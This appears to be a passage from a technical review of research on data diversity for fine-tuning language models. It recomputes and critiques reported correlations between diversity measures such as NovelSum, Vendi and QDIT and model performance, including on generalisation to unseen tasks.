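The log-determinant's correlations are not quite comparable with the others. The log-determinant is minus infinity for any dataset that contains exact duplicates, and Pearson's correlation is undefined for infinite values, so Yang and colleagues must have dropped those datasets or replaced the values.

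### How NovelSum works

Yang and colleagues concluded from these failures that a good measure should give most weight to an example's close neighbours and also account for density. A small distance should count for more in crowded regions such as mathematics and code, where a model can still learn different things from similar texts.

NovelSum adds up the novelty $v(x_i)$ of every example in the dataset:

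$$v(x_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{1}{\pi_i(j)^{\alpha}}\;\sigma(x_j)^{\beta}\; d_{ij}.$$

Here $\pi_i(j)$ is the rank of $x_j$ by distance from $x_i$, with the nearest example ranked 1. The density factor $\sigma(x_j)$ is 1 divided by the total distance from $x_j$ to its $K$ nearest examples in the pool, so it is large in crowded regions. The main experiments use $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $K = 10$.

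Take three instructions from the toy pool: the poem, the summary and the Python sort. The distances are 0.5 between poem and summary, 0.9 between poem and sort, and 0.8 between summary and sort. Without the density factor ($\beta = 0$), the novelties are

- poem: 0.5 + 0.9/2 = 0.95
- summary: 0.5 + 0.8/2 = 0.90
- Python sort: 0.8 + 0.9/2 = 1.25

for a total of 3.10. Replacing the sort with the plain quadratic gives the same total, because the quadratic is just as far from the poem and the summary.

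The density factor breaks the tie. With $K = 1$, it is 1/0.1 = 10 for the Python sort, whose nearest neighbour in the pool is the Java sort, and 1/0.2 = 5 for the quadratic. For the poem and the summary it is 2. Multiplying each distance by the square root of the other example's factor gives

- poem: √2 × 0.5 + √10 × 0.9/2 = 2.13
- summary: √2 × 0.5 + √10 × 0.8/2 = 1.97
- Python sort: √2 × 0.8 + √2 × 0.9/2 = 1.77

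for a total of 5.87. With the quadratic in place of the sort, the total is only 5.08. NovelSum therefore prefers the subset with the Python sort, which comes from a denser part of the pool.

Yang and colleagues also checked the formula in a simulation with 150 points in a plane. NovelSum scored a selection that balances distance and density above one from K-Center-Greedy, and both above a redundant one. They had chosen this order beforehand, so the simulation shows that the formula works as intended but doesn't test whether the order is right.

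### What drives the 0.97

The full results for Llama list 53 training runs. Yang and colleagues say they left three of these, which used a selector based on NovelSum, out of the correlations. Of the other 50, 24 used datasets padded with copies and 5 used a single source. For Qwen, these two groups make up 15 of the 25 runs. Only the remaining 21 Llama runs and 10 Qwen runs resemble a developer's problem of choosing 10,000 different examples from one pool.

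The padded datasets differ from the others in more than diversity. A dataset with 100 distinct examples contains each one 100 times, and the model makes three passes through the dataset, so it trains on each example 300 times. With so much repetition, it is likely to memorise them. The model's performance figure was −1.35, compared with 1.20 for random samples from the pool. A simple count of distinct examples would also have predicted a poor result.

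Among the single-source datasets, people wrote the answers in Dolly, while OpenAI models wrote those in Alpaca, ShareGPT and UltraChat. GPT-4, the judge on both tests, may score some of these writers' answers higher for reasons unrelated to diversity. Yang and colleagues assume that average quality is similar across sources, but as a precaution they used only one run from each.

Yang and colleagues' main results table gives the average NovelSum score and performance for ten kinds of dataset, so the correlation can be recomputed without these two groups. The calculation below is this report's own. It uses the published averages for the four selection rules in the table and for random sampling from the full pool, with Llama-3-8B as the base model.

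| Selection rule | NovelSum | Deviation from mean | Performance | Deviation from mean | Product of deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling from clusters | 0.693 | 0.0132 | 1.32 | 0.094 | 0.00124 |
| K-Center-Greedy | 0.687 | 0.0072 | 1.31 | 0.084 | 0.00060 |
| Random | 0.675 | −0.0048 | 1.20 | −0.026 | 0.00012 |
| Greedy facility location | 0.673 | −0.0068 | 1.25 | 0.024 | −0.00016 |
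| DEITA's filter | 0.671 | −0.0088 | 1.05 | −0.176 | 0.00155 |

The means are 0.6798 and 1.226. Pearson's correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the two sums of squared deviations multiplied together:

$$r = \frac{0.00336}{\sqrt{0.000373 \times 0.0481}} \approx 0.79.$$

For Qwen, the same steps give $0.0344/\sqrt{0.00912 \times 0.214} \approx 0.78$. On all ten rows of the Llama table, Pearson's correlation is 0.96.

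So the correlation falls to about 0.8 on both models. That would still be useful if it were reliable, but with only five data points, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the Llama figure runs from about −0.3 to 0.99.

The drop doesn't mean that the relationship is different among the realistic datasets. An increase of 0.01 in NovelSum goes with about 0.09 more performance among the five rows and 0.10 among all ten. What changes is the range of scores, which is about ten times as wide with all ten rows. If performance depends on a score with slope $b$, the score has standard deviation $\sigma_x$ and everything else contributes noise with standard deviation $s$, then

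$$r = \frac{b\,\sigma_x}{\sqrt{b^2\sigma_x^2 + s^2}}.$$

With $b\sigma_x = s$, the correlation between diversity scores and model performance is 0.71. Tripling the spread of the scores raises it to 0.95, although the score is no better at telling two similar datasets apart. Including very repetitive datasets widens the spread and so raises the correlation.

The table shows the same recalculation for three older measures. The columns for all datasets show the published averages of Pearson's and Spearman's correlations, while those for the five rows show Pearson's only.

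| Measure | Llama, all datasets | Llama, five rows | Qwen, all datasets | Qwen, five rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Average distance | 0.76 | −0.07 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | −0.13 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.83 |

NovelSum is the only one of the four measures with a clear positive correlation with performance on both models. On Llama, the older measures mostly lose their apparent predictive value once the extreme datasets are removed. On Qwen, though, plain average distance did slightly better than NovelSum. The subset selected by greedy facility location had the lowest NovelSum score of the five Qwen subsets, but it produced the third-best model, 0.36 ahead of random sampling.

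Yang and colleagues could compare settings for NovelSum on the same Llama datasets that gave its correlation of 0.97, an advantage the older measures lacked. The correlation fell to 0.81 with $\alpha = 2$, 0.76 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.91 without the density factor. The Qwen figure of 0.90 comes from a fairer test if they kept the Llama settings, but that test used the same pool, selectors and two benchmarks.

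### Selecting data with NovelSum

A more demanding test is to use the measure to select new data and see whether the model improves. NovelSelect starts with an empty subset and repeatedly adds the example that is most novel relative to those already chosen. The table shows averages over three runs with Llama-3-8B.

| Selection rule | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (% wins) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.18 | 75.47 |
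| DEITA's filter | 6.17 | 72.57 |
| Greedy facility location | 6.21 | 75.91 |
| K-Center-Greedy | 6.33 | 75.30 |
| Equal sampling from clusters | 6.33 | 75.46 |
| NovelSelect | 6.47 | 78.07 |

NovelSelect did best on both tests. It also had the highest NovelSum score, 0.762, and adding it to the five Llama rows as a sixth point raises the correlation from 0.79 to 0.90. This added point is better evidence for NovelSum than another repetitive dataset would be. NovelSelect's leads over the next-best rule are modest, at 0.14 points and 2.2 percentage points, and Yang and colleagues don't report how much the three runs varied.

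It is less clear that density explains the success. The novelty formula uses only the density of the other examples, so a candidate's own density doesn't affect whether NovelSelect picks it. If the poem and the summary are already in the subset, the Python sort and the quadratic tie with a novelty of 1.77, even though adding the sort would lead to the higher NovelSum.

NovelSelect's subsets have the highest average distance of all (0.821), but lower cluster entropy than random samples (9.23 against 9.80 bits) and the same facility location score as K-Center-Greedy. NovelSelect seems to select widely spaced examples, much as K-Center-Greedy does, rather than balance distance and density.

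### Response length and token variety

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), a third team whose first author is called Li, dealt with quality more directly in *From Macro to Micro*. They collected 117,000 instructions from Alpaca, ShareGPT, Dolly and a small curated set called LIMA, discarded the original responses and had one model, Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron, write new ones. As a result, adding more Dolly instructions to a dataset doesn't also add Dolly's original answers.

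They varied the diversity of topics, tags and tokens. They found topics by clustering embeddings and assigned tags with a method like InsTag's. For tokens, they counted only those that occur between 10 and 500 times in the data, because more frequent ones are mostly function words and word fragments, and rarer ones are mostly names and typos. They applied each strategy once to the instructions and once to the responses, usually in seven steps from the lowest to the highest diversity it could reach.

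The score comes from pairwise comparisons on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. A score of 50 means the model did as well as one trained on 10,000 random examples. The next table shows how many points Llama-2-7B gained from the lowest diversity to the highest, according to a fitted line.

| Examples | Instructions: topics | Instructions: tags | Instructions: tokens | Responses: topics | Responses: tags | Responses: tokens |
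|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.4 | 4.9 | −5.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 20,000 | 1.7 | 3.8 | −2.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| 30,000 | 1.5 | 2.1 | −1.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 10.1 |

More topics and more tags helped at every dataset size, though the gain from varied instructions shrank as the datasets grew. Tags had a larger effect than topics, which is weak evidence in favor of InsTag. But each strategy's scale runs between its own extremes, so an equal step on two scales may not be an equal change in diversity. Token variety had the largest effect when applied to responses, but it was harmful when applied to instructions. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because the model learns to produce only the responses, so variety there affects training directly.

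Li and colleagues also computed several general measures for all their datasets of 10,000 examples and correlated them with the scores.

| Measure | On instructions | On responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | −0.21 | 0.73 |
| Token entropy | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Embedding distance | 0.11 | −0.44 |
| Share of distinct words or word pieces | −0.36 | −0.47 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | −0.02 |

Response length, which is not really a measure of diversity, predicted performance best. Token entropy, which is high when a dataset uses many tokens about equally often, came second. Average embedding distance was nearly useless as a predictor when measured on instructions, and when measured on responses, greater distance went with worse performance.

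The correlation of 0.42 for Self-BLEU, the best measure on the instruction side, is hard to interpret. Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with the rest of the dataset, so a high value means low diversity. Taken literally, the correlation means that models did better with more repetitive instructions, which would fit the harmful effect of token variety. Li and colleagues take it as support for diverse instructions, so they may have reversed the sign of Self-BLEU before computing the correlation.

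### Is length the real cause?

Length can make a diversity measure look predictive even if diversity has no effect. Longer responses contain more different tokens, and longer texts activate more SAE features. Length has a correlation of 0.73 with performance. If token entropy had a correlation of 0.8 with length and no effect of its own, its correlation with performance would be about 0.8 × 0.73, or 0.58, which is the figure Li and colleagues found.

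Length can also hide an effect. A long text repeats common words, so its share of distinct words falls as it grows. If long responses produce better models, this share will correlate negatively with performance whether or not varied wording helps.

Li and colleagues tested the first possibility by repeating their response-token strategy with responses of about 500 tokens each. Scores still rose with token variety, much as before, so the researchers concluded that length is probably incidental. The experiment supports an effect of token variety beyond length, but it cannot show that length has no effect, because length did not vary. Testing that would require changing the length while holding token variety fixed.

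In another experiment, they counted whole words instead of the model's own tokens, and the relationship with performance disappeared. This makes the token result harder to explain, because if a varied vocabulary were what helped, counting words should have worked roughly as well. Perhaps something more specific to tokens matters, or the effect is less stable than the main results suggest.

Another concern is that the judge was the same Nemotron model that wrote the responses, so it might favour models that imitate it closely. Li and colleagues checked this fairly well. The trend held with GPT-4o and a Qwen model as judges, and on two benchmarks with checkable answers.

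Length is no more reliable as a general guide to good data. *Optimsyn* (2026) compares existing fine-tuning datasets and finds that larger datasets and longer texts don't consistently give better results, while some medium-sized, higher-quality datasets do well. Differences in quality between sources can outweigh the effect of length that Li and colleagues saw within one source of responses.

### Changing only the number of seed problems

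Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, controlled the diversity of seven datasets by changing the number of seed problems used to generate each one. They took between 0.1 and 10 percent of the roughly 7,400 training problems in GSM8K, a school mathematics test, as seeds and had GPT-4.1 write variations on each. The 0.1 percent dataset had about seven seeds with 999 variations each, and the 10 percent dataset had about 740 seeds with nine variations each. All seven datasets were therefore about the same size. GPT-5.2 wrote all the solutions.

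Their score compares a dataset with a reference, here a synthetic dataset that uses every GSM8K training problem as a seed. It separates two ways of falling short: containing material unlike anything in the reference (low fidelity) and covering the reference unevenly (low diversity). Let $N$ be the average distance from an example to its nearest reference example. Let $W$ be the average distance under the cheapest matching that uses every reference example equally, and $\kappa$ the average distance between two randomly drawn reference examples. Then

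$$\text{fidelity} = e^{-N/\kappa}, \qquad \text{diversity} = e^{-(W-N)/\kappa}.$$

Suppose the reference consists of the Python sort and the poem, so $\kappa = 0.45$ (two random draws can pick the same example). A dataset with the Python sort and the Java sort is close to the reference, with $N = 0.05$ and a fidelity of 0.89. But one of the sorts has to be matched with the poem, so $W$ is 0.45 and diversity is only 0.41. If the dataset instead contains the Java sort and the poem, $W$ and $N$ are both 0.05 and diversity is 1.

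Across the seven datasets, the diversity score had a correlation of 0.973 with the GSM8K accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B after tuning. Fidelity had a correlation of −0.67, which was not statistically significant.

This result is cleaner than NovelSum's 0.97 because size, style and solution writer hardly varied, but it is also narrower. Both the diversity score and accuracy rise with the number of seeds, so the seed count alone would have predicted accuracy well. The range is again extreme, since few developers would build a dataset from seven problems. The seeds also come from GSM8K's training problems and the test is GSM8K, so adding seeds covers more of the kinds of problem in the test. The experiment shows that covering more of a known target helps, but not that diversity helps on tasks the developer did not have in mind.

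### Three hundred subsets of one pool

Jung and colleagues used far more datasets. They studied two tasks, mathematics and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), and used one model to generate a pool of 1.5 million examples for each. They drew about 300 subsets in total, in a few fixed sizes for each task, and trained models on them. They then tested the models on seven benchmarks per task that were not sources for the pool.

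Random subsets of one pool all have nearly the same diversity, so Jung and colleagues built subsets that varied more. They sampled evenly from clusters to make more diverse subsets, and repeatedly added near neighbours of examples already chosen to make less diverse ones. They also mixed the different kinds of subset. They did this with both gradients and embeddings so that the subsets would differ on both kinds of measure. The table gives the Spearman correlations between diversity and performance.

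| Measure | Mathematics | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi score of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of word pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Average perplexity | −0.63 | 0.60 |
| Entropy of reasoning skills | 0.81 | not measured |
| G-Vendi (gradients) | 0.90 | 0.89 |

These correlations are the strongest evidence that a diversity score can predict performance, because they are based on so many subsets. Ordinary embedding measures also predicted performance reasonably well, even average distance, which Su and colleagues advise against. But the correlation for perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text, changed sign between the tasks, so a measure that works for one kind of data may be misleading for another.

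Diversity could also outweigh size. Some subsets of 10,000 mathematics problems led to better results on the unseen benchmarks than less diverse subsets of 100,000. Size mattered more on the test sets of GSM8K and MATH, the datasets that supplied the pool's sample problems. Very low diversity still hurt results there, but above a certain level, more diversity did not reliably help.

Subsets built from near neighbours are narrower than those a developer would normally choose, so the correlation among realistic subsets may be lower, as it was for NovelSum. Using a single generator keeps the source constant, but the subsets may still differ in the correctness, difficulty or length of their examples.

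### What a controlled test needs

Adding a source can even do harm when a model can predict the answer from the source. Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, studied chest X-rays from two scanners. A radiology resident named scanners as the main source of diversity in practice. Training on images from both scanners led the classifier to rely on a shortcut instead of signs of disease. Image and metadata diversity measures that don't use a reference dataset had a correlation with accuracy of at most 0.4. These results provide little evidence about language models because they come from image classifiers trained from scratch, but instruction data has a similar weakness if each source has its own subjects and answer style.

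A convincing test would draw all its subsets from one pool and use one writer for all the responses. The subsets would have the same number of distinct examples, the same mix of lengths, and similar quality and difficulty scores. Matching only the averages is not enough, because a few very long or very bad examples can affect training while barely changing an average.

Most of the subsets should be ones a developer might use, including random samples and the output of several selectors. Deliberately narrow subsets are useful for checking that a measure detects obvious repetition, but the correlation between diversity scores and performance should be calculated separately for them. Researchers should fix the measure's settings before they see any results. They should also train more than one model on each subset so that they can tell a real difference from variation between runs.

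None of the four studies of language data reports correlations under all these conditions. Li and colleagues came closest to meeting the conditions on quality and length, but compared the general measures on datasets whose lengths differed. Jung and colleagues had the most subsets, but did not match them for length.

The number of subsets matters because realistic subsets differ so little. With 20 independent subsets, a correlation of 0.8 would have a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.55 to 0.92. This excludes zero but is too wide to distinguish a good measure from a slightly better one. Yang and colleagues' 50 Llama runs come from only 20 different recipes, and 13 of those use copies or a single source.

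## Does diverse data make models more robust?

Calling a model robust can mean at least three things: that its worst answers to ordinary requests are still decent, that it can handle kinds of task missing from its training data, or that it behaves safely when a harmful request is unlike any in that data. Researchers test these in different ways, and a dataset could improve one without improving the others.

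The evidence that diverse data helps is strongest for unseen tasks. In controlled experiments, small models fail completely on new tasks until their training data contains enough different tasks, and experiments with larger models mostly find that diversity helps too. One study of an old model found small improvements in the model's worst answers to ordinary requests in most comparisons. The few experiments on unfamiliar harmful requests give mixed results.

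### How QDIT combines quality and diversity

Bukharin and colleagues designed their selector, QDIT, to control quality and diversity together. Its measure of diversity is facility location, which is high when every example in the pool has a similar one in the subset. If $d(A)$ is the facility location of the subset $A$ and $q(a)$ is the quality score of a candidate $a$, QDIT adds the candidate with the largest value of

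$$(1-\alpha)\,\big[d(A \cup \{a\}) - d(A)\big] + \alpha\, q(a)$$

and repeats this until it reaches the budget. With $\alpha = 1$ it simply takes the examples with the highest quality, and with $\alpha = 0$ it ignores quality. Bukharin and colleagues cite the 1978 guarantee for $\alpha = 0$. The guarantee also covers the mixed score if no quality score is negative, because adding a fixed amount for each example preserves diminishing returns.

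Suppose QDIT has already selected the Python sort and the quadratic for a child from the toy pool. With the similarities used earlier, adding the Java sort would raise facility location by 0.1, while adding the poem would raise it by 0.8. If the Java sort has a quality of 0.9 and the poem 0.5, then with $\alpha = 0.5$ QDIT picks the poem, which scores 0.65 against 0.50 for the Java sort. With $\alpha = 0.7$, it picks the Java sort, which scores 0.66 against 0.59 for the poem.

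The balance also shifts toward quality during selection, because a candidate's diversity gain shrinks as the subset fills up while its quality stays the same. The gain is a sum over the whole pool, so the same $\alpha$ gives diversity more weight in a pool of a million examples than in one of 15,000, unless the user rescales the two parts.

In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, values of $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.9 usually worked best. Performance dropped at 0.1, where diversity dominates, and at 1.

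### Worst-case results on five pools

Bukharin and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from each of three large pools: UltraChat, LMSYS-Chat (a million conversations between users and chatbots) and a mix of 270,000 examples that included Alpaca and Dolly. They also selected 3,000 from Alpaca and 1,000 from Dolly alone. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 on each subset and tested each resulting model on five collections of instructions.

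A reward model scored each answer, and Claude 2 compared it with the answer from a model trained on all of Alpaca, judging each pair in both orders. The head-to-head score is 1 if wins and losses balance, 2 if the tested model always wins and 0 if it always loses.

The worst-case reward score is the average over the 10 percent of instructions where the model did worst. The worst-case head-to-head score covers the 10 percent of instructions that were hardest according to the reward model.

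| Pool | Reward: random | Reward: quality only | Reward: QDIT | Head-to-head: random | Head-to-head: quality only | Head-to-head: QDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 2.620 | 3.405 | 3.497 | 1.074 | 1.175 | 1.280 |
| Mixed | 2.260 | 2.973 | 3.054 | 0.940 | 0.989 | 0.973 |
| LMSYS-Chat | 2.575 | 3.391 | 3.551 | 1.057 | 1.052 | 1.149 |
| Alpaca | 2.105 | 2.306 | 2.513 | 0.931 | 0.873 | 0.924 |
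| Dolly | 1.474 | 2.082 | 2.229 | 0.632 | 0.681 | 0.742 |

QDIT had a higher worst-case reward score than quality-only selection on all five pools, by 5.2 percent on average, and a higher head-to-head score on four. On Alpaca, it still scored slightly below random selection, at 0.924 against 0.931.

Each of QDIT's leads over quality-only selection is hard to distinguish from noise. Where QDIT wins, it leads by 0.05 to 0.11, but the hardest tenth of the test probably contains only about 90 instructions, so chance alone could easily move a score by 0.08. Winning on four of the five pools is somewhat better evidence than any single result, though all five experiments use the same base model and test instructions.

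QDIT seems to help the worst answers more than the average, as Bukharin and colleagues emphasise, but not several times as much. Its average lead over quality-only selection was 0.14 points on the worst tenth and roughly 0.09 on all instructions, and it was slightly behind on the best tenth. The average reward score rose by only 1.5 percent, but percentages exaggerate the contrast because reward scores have no natural zero and the worst-case gain is divided by a smaller number.

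### The reward model as scorer and judge

The judge may not be independent of the data selection. Bukharin and colleagues used ChatGPT to score quality for Alpaca, but for the other four pools they used a reward model trained on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. The same model very likely scored the test answers too. They don't say so outright, but they call their test score the "HH Score", apparently after the same data, and describe no other reward model.

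If so, both quality-only selection and QDIT trained on examples that the judge already scored highly, while random selection did not. The reward score then probably overstates their leads over random selection. The results are consistent with this. Quality-only selection achieved 80 to 90 percent of QDIT's worst-case gain over random selection on the four pools that the reward model rated, but only about half on Alpaca, which ChatGPT rated.

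The overlap between scorer and judge can't easily explain QDIT's lead over quality-only selection, though. Quality-only selection follows the reward model's scores more closely, so it should benefit more from the overlap.

The overlap also affects the head-to-head results, because Bukharin and colleagues used the reward model to pick the hardest instructions. For some of these, the reward model may give almost any answer a low score, even though the instructions aren't difficult for models. Bukharin and colleagues repeated the worst-case comparison on Alpaca with four different language models as judges, and QDIT beat quality-only selection each time. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to a quirk of Claude 2, but the repeats don't test whether the selected instructions are difficult.

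### Why the worst answers might improve

Bukharin and colleagues suggest that a diverse subset is more likely to contain an example close to each test instruction. One test instruction was a request for help creating a short video. The closest example in the quality-only subset was unrelated, and the model trained on that subset repeated the user's requirements. QDIT's subset contained a request for a short video about nutrition, and the model trained on it gave useful suggestions. For every pool, more of the test instructions had their closest example in QDIT's subset than in the quality-only subset.

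This mechanism would make a model better at requests that resemble something in the pool, but it gives no reason to expect better answers to requests unlike anything in it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't firmly attribute the improvement to coverage of the test.

Diversity also helps on standard benchmarks, where selecting for quality alone sometimes weakens a particular ability. On DROP, a reading comprehension test that often requires counting or arithmetic, models trained on UltraChat data scored 26.2 with random selection, 17.0 with quality-only selection and 26.7 with QDIT. The scores for Alpaca were similar, at 26.3, 19.6 and 27.0. On the other three pools, however, quality-only selection beat random selection on DROP, so the damage depends on what the quality filter discards.

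Not every way of adding diversity protected worst-case performance. Bukharin and colleagues also tried a threshold filter like DEITA's and a version that picks the best examples from each of many clusters. On UltraChat, both had slightly lower average scores than QDIT and often much lower worst-case scores. A weakness of the cluster version is that it must select from every cluster, even those where all the examples are bad.

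On UltraChat, increasing the subset beyond 50,000 examples hardly improved the average reward score and could lower the worst-case score. Bukharin and colleagues think this is because the extra examples have lower quality scores.

There is modest evidence that adding diversity to a quality filter improves a model's worst answers. Later comparisons of QDIT on newer models, such as the one in the MIG paper, report benchmark averages and don't test the worst cases.

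### Rewriting strings

Havrilla and colleagues conclude from their survey that diversity mainly helps on tests that differ from the training data, and quality on tests that resemble it. They cite the example of Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of more than 1,600 types of task. Models trained on more types did better on held-out tasks, but going beyond 64 examples per type made little difference.

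Wei and colleagues' early experiment increased the number of task types and the amount of data together, so it couldn't separate their effects. In *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), Zhang, Wang and Charton avoided this problem by fixing the number of examples and using a task simple enough to control completely. They had first reported the experiments in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024).

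Each example consists of a replacement rule and a string of letters. The model has to apply the rule once, to the leftmost match. For instance, the rule *iss → art* turns *mississippi* into *martissippi*. The rule serves as the instruction and the string as the input. Because chains of such rules can in principle carry out any computation, the researchers consider the task a reasonable simplified version of instruction following.

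Small transformers were trained from scratch and tested on 100,000 examples with rules that were not in the training data. Every training set contained a million examples, but the number of different rules varied. A set with 100 rules had 10,000 examples of each rule, while a set with 10,000 rules had only 100 of each.

Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new rules, even with thousands of examples of each training rule. Accuracy rose steeply at around 400 rules, and models trained on 1,000 or more always learned to apply new ones.

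A likely reason is that a model can memorise what to do with each of a few rules, but with many rules it is easier to learn the general procedure. Results from a variant of the task fit this explanation. In this variant, some rules didn't match the string, and the correct answer was to return it unchanged. Models trained on few rules returned every string unchanged, including those they should have rewritten. Models trained on more than about 400 rules handled both cases, and it hardly mattered whether 10 or 50 percent of the examples had no match.

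### Different rules and different inputs

Training on many rules was not enough if the rules were too alike. Zhang and colleagues restricted the rules to patterns such as repeated letters (*aaabbbccc*), repeated blocks (*abcabc*) or mirrored blocks (*abccba*). They trained models on patterns with many repetitions and tested them on patterns with few. Models trained on one kind of pattern never generalised, and combining the first two kinds didn't help. Models trained on all three did generalise, even to rules with no pattern, but only if they had seen enough rules. They failed with 500 rules and reached high accuracy with 5,000.

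In Stirling's terms, variety alone wasn't enough; the rules also needed some disparity. Counting the distinct rules would not have shown the difference.

The strings also mattered. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how many times the text to be replaced occurred in the string. The test strings contained 1 to 20 occurrences.

| Occurrences in training strings | 2,000 rules | 1,000 rules | 500 rules | 200 rules |
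|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 88% | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 84% | 59% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 73% | 28% | 7% | 0% |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 94% | 94% | 62% | 0% |

With 500 rules, varied strings raised performance from almost total failure to 62 percent accuracy, but with 200 rules they made no difference. The threshold of about 400 rules therefore depends on the inputs, and presumably also on the model and the task, so it can't be assumed to hold for other data.

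### Uneven data

Real datasets contain far more examples of some tasks than of others. To imitate this, Zhang and colleagues distributed the million examples unevenly over the rules. With 10,000 rules or more, unevenness did little harm. With 1,000 rules, accuracy fell sharply once the distribution became uneven enough. (The paper gives two opposite accounts of which settings are harmful, but the intended meaning is clear from the rest.)

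They explain the drop by saying that rules with less than 0.1 percent of the examples are hardly visible to the model, so it effectively trains on fewer than 500 rules. This can't be the whole explanation, because 0.1 percent of a million-example training set is 1,000 examples, and models trained on 10,000 evenly distributed rules generalised with only 100 examples of each. Perhaps the common rules, rather than the rarity of the others, cause the drop by making memorisation worthwhile.

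In practice, balance matters less when variety is high. This partly supports measures that ignore balance, such as tag coverage.

### From toy rules to pretrained models

Unlike a model trained from scratch on letters, a pretrained language model can already replace text, so Zhang and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 7B a harder version of the task. It also had to encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters a given number of places in the alphabet. The model was trained on 40,000 examples and again needed many different rules among them. With few rules, it solved only the cases where nothing had to change.

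In *Only-IF* (2024), a longer version of the work, they replaced letters with algebra. Mistral-7B received a rule such as

$$a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$$

and an expression containing, say, $(2x+5)^2 - (3y-6)^2$. It had to recognise that $a$ stands for $2x+5$ and $b$ for $3y-6$, then rewrite that part. With 50,000 examples in total, accuracy on unseen rules rose as the training data covered more rules, even though the model saw each one less often.

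These experiments show that, for a fixed number of training examples, models generalize better to new instructions when the examples cover more distinct instructions, at least when that number of distinct instructions is small. The results are less informative about the choices developers usually face. Alpaca has 52,000 distinct instructions, and even a random sample covers many kinds of task, so most realistic subsets may already be past the point where the sharp rise occurs.

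### Mixing general instructions into code data

Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on programming. They began with 20,000 coding examples and replaced some with examples from Alpaca. The table shows the average score across two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, and stricter versions of both.

| Alpaca examples out of 20,000 | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | CodeQwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2 | 65.4 |
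| 1,000 | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| 2,000 | 67.2 | 68.1 |
| 3,000 | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| 4,000 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| 5,000 | 64.5 | 66.9 |

A small share of general instructions helped both models, and larger shares helped less. The best mixture raised the average by about 3 points. (With 4,000 Alpaca examples, the two models' scores agree to the last digit on all four tests, so one of these rows is probably a copying error.)

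For DeepSeek-Coder, nearly all of the gain came from HumanEval, where the score rose from 62.2 to 68.3, or ten more problems solved out of 164. Its MBPP score fell from 75.7 to 75.4. CodeQwen improved on both tests, which makes the result more credible, but the best share of Alpaca data was also chosen using these same tests.

Zhang and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-Coder did better when trained on 20,000 mixed examples than on 75,000 coding examples, which gave a score of 66.4. The comparison is not quite fair, because another team trained the 75,000-example model, and Zhang and colleagues' own experiments at that size updated all of the model's parameters instead of a small set of added ones. In those experiments, seven of the eight mixtures beat coding data alone, by up to 2 points, and one did slightly worse.

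The programming test also doesn't measure performance on unseen types of task, because most of the training data was still code. It shows that adding some data from other fields can improve performance in the target field. Havrilla and colleagues describe another study in which data from other fields helped when there was little data from the target field, but made little difference when there was a lot.

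### Variety or the missing ingredient?

The experiments on general-purpose models in *Only-IF* are closer to a developer's situation. Zhang and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B on UltraInteract, a dataset of difficult reasoning problems, mostly in mathematics and code. They then added either more UltraInteract or examples from OpenOrca, which covers a broader range of instructions. They measured instruction following with IFEval.

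| Training data | All tests | Instruction following | All other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 UltraInteract | 39.1 | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 44.9 | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| 80,000 UltraInteract | 41.7 | 24.7 | 51.6 |
| 60,000 UltraInteract, 20,000 OpenOrca | 45.9 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Quadrupling the amount of UltraInteract data did not improve instruction following, while replacing part of it with OpenOrca raised the score by about 18 points. On the other tests, the mixture scored 1.8 points higher than UltraInteract alone with 20,000 examples and 0.4 points lower with 80,000.

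Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that diversity matters more than quantity. This is true of the average over all tests, but nearly all of the advantage at 80,000 examples comes from one ability that UltraInteract barely teaches. A developer who knew about the gap could have fixed it with any suitable data, so the experiment doesn't show that broad variety makes a model better at everything.

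The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on how narrow the original data was, and UltraInteract is much narrower than a pool such as Tulu 3. Diversity can still help, because a developer often doesn't know which abilities a dataset lacks, and a varied mixture is a reasonable way to cover unknown gaps.

The published version, *Diversification Catalyzes Language Models' Instruction Generalization To Unseen Semantics* (2025), concludes that general-purpose models consistently benefit more from a broader range of domains than they lose from having less data for a specific task. For specialised models, it recommends a balanced mix of data from inside and outside the field. This fits the code results above, where the benefit shrank once Alpaca made up more than a tenth of the data.

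### Later evidence on unseen tasks

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the general pattern. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) studied small transformers that had to infer a task from examples in their input, such as predicting draws from an urn or fitting a line. In many settings, the models behaved as if they had memorised the training tasks when there were few of them, but switched to a general solution when there were more. This closely parallels the string experiments, but it again concerns simple tasks and models trained from scratch.

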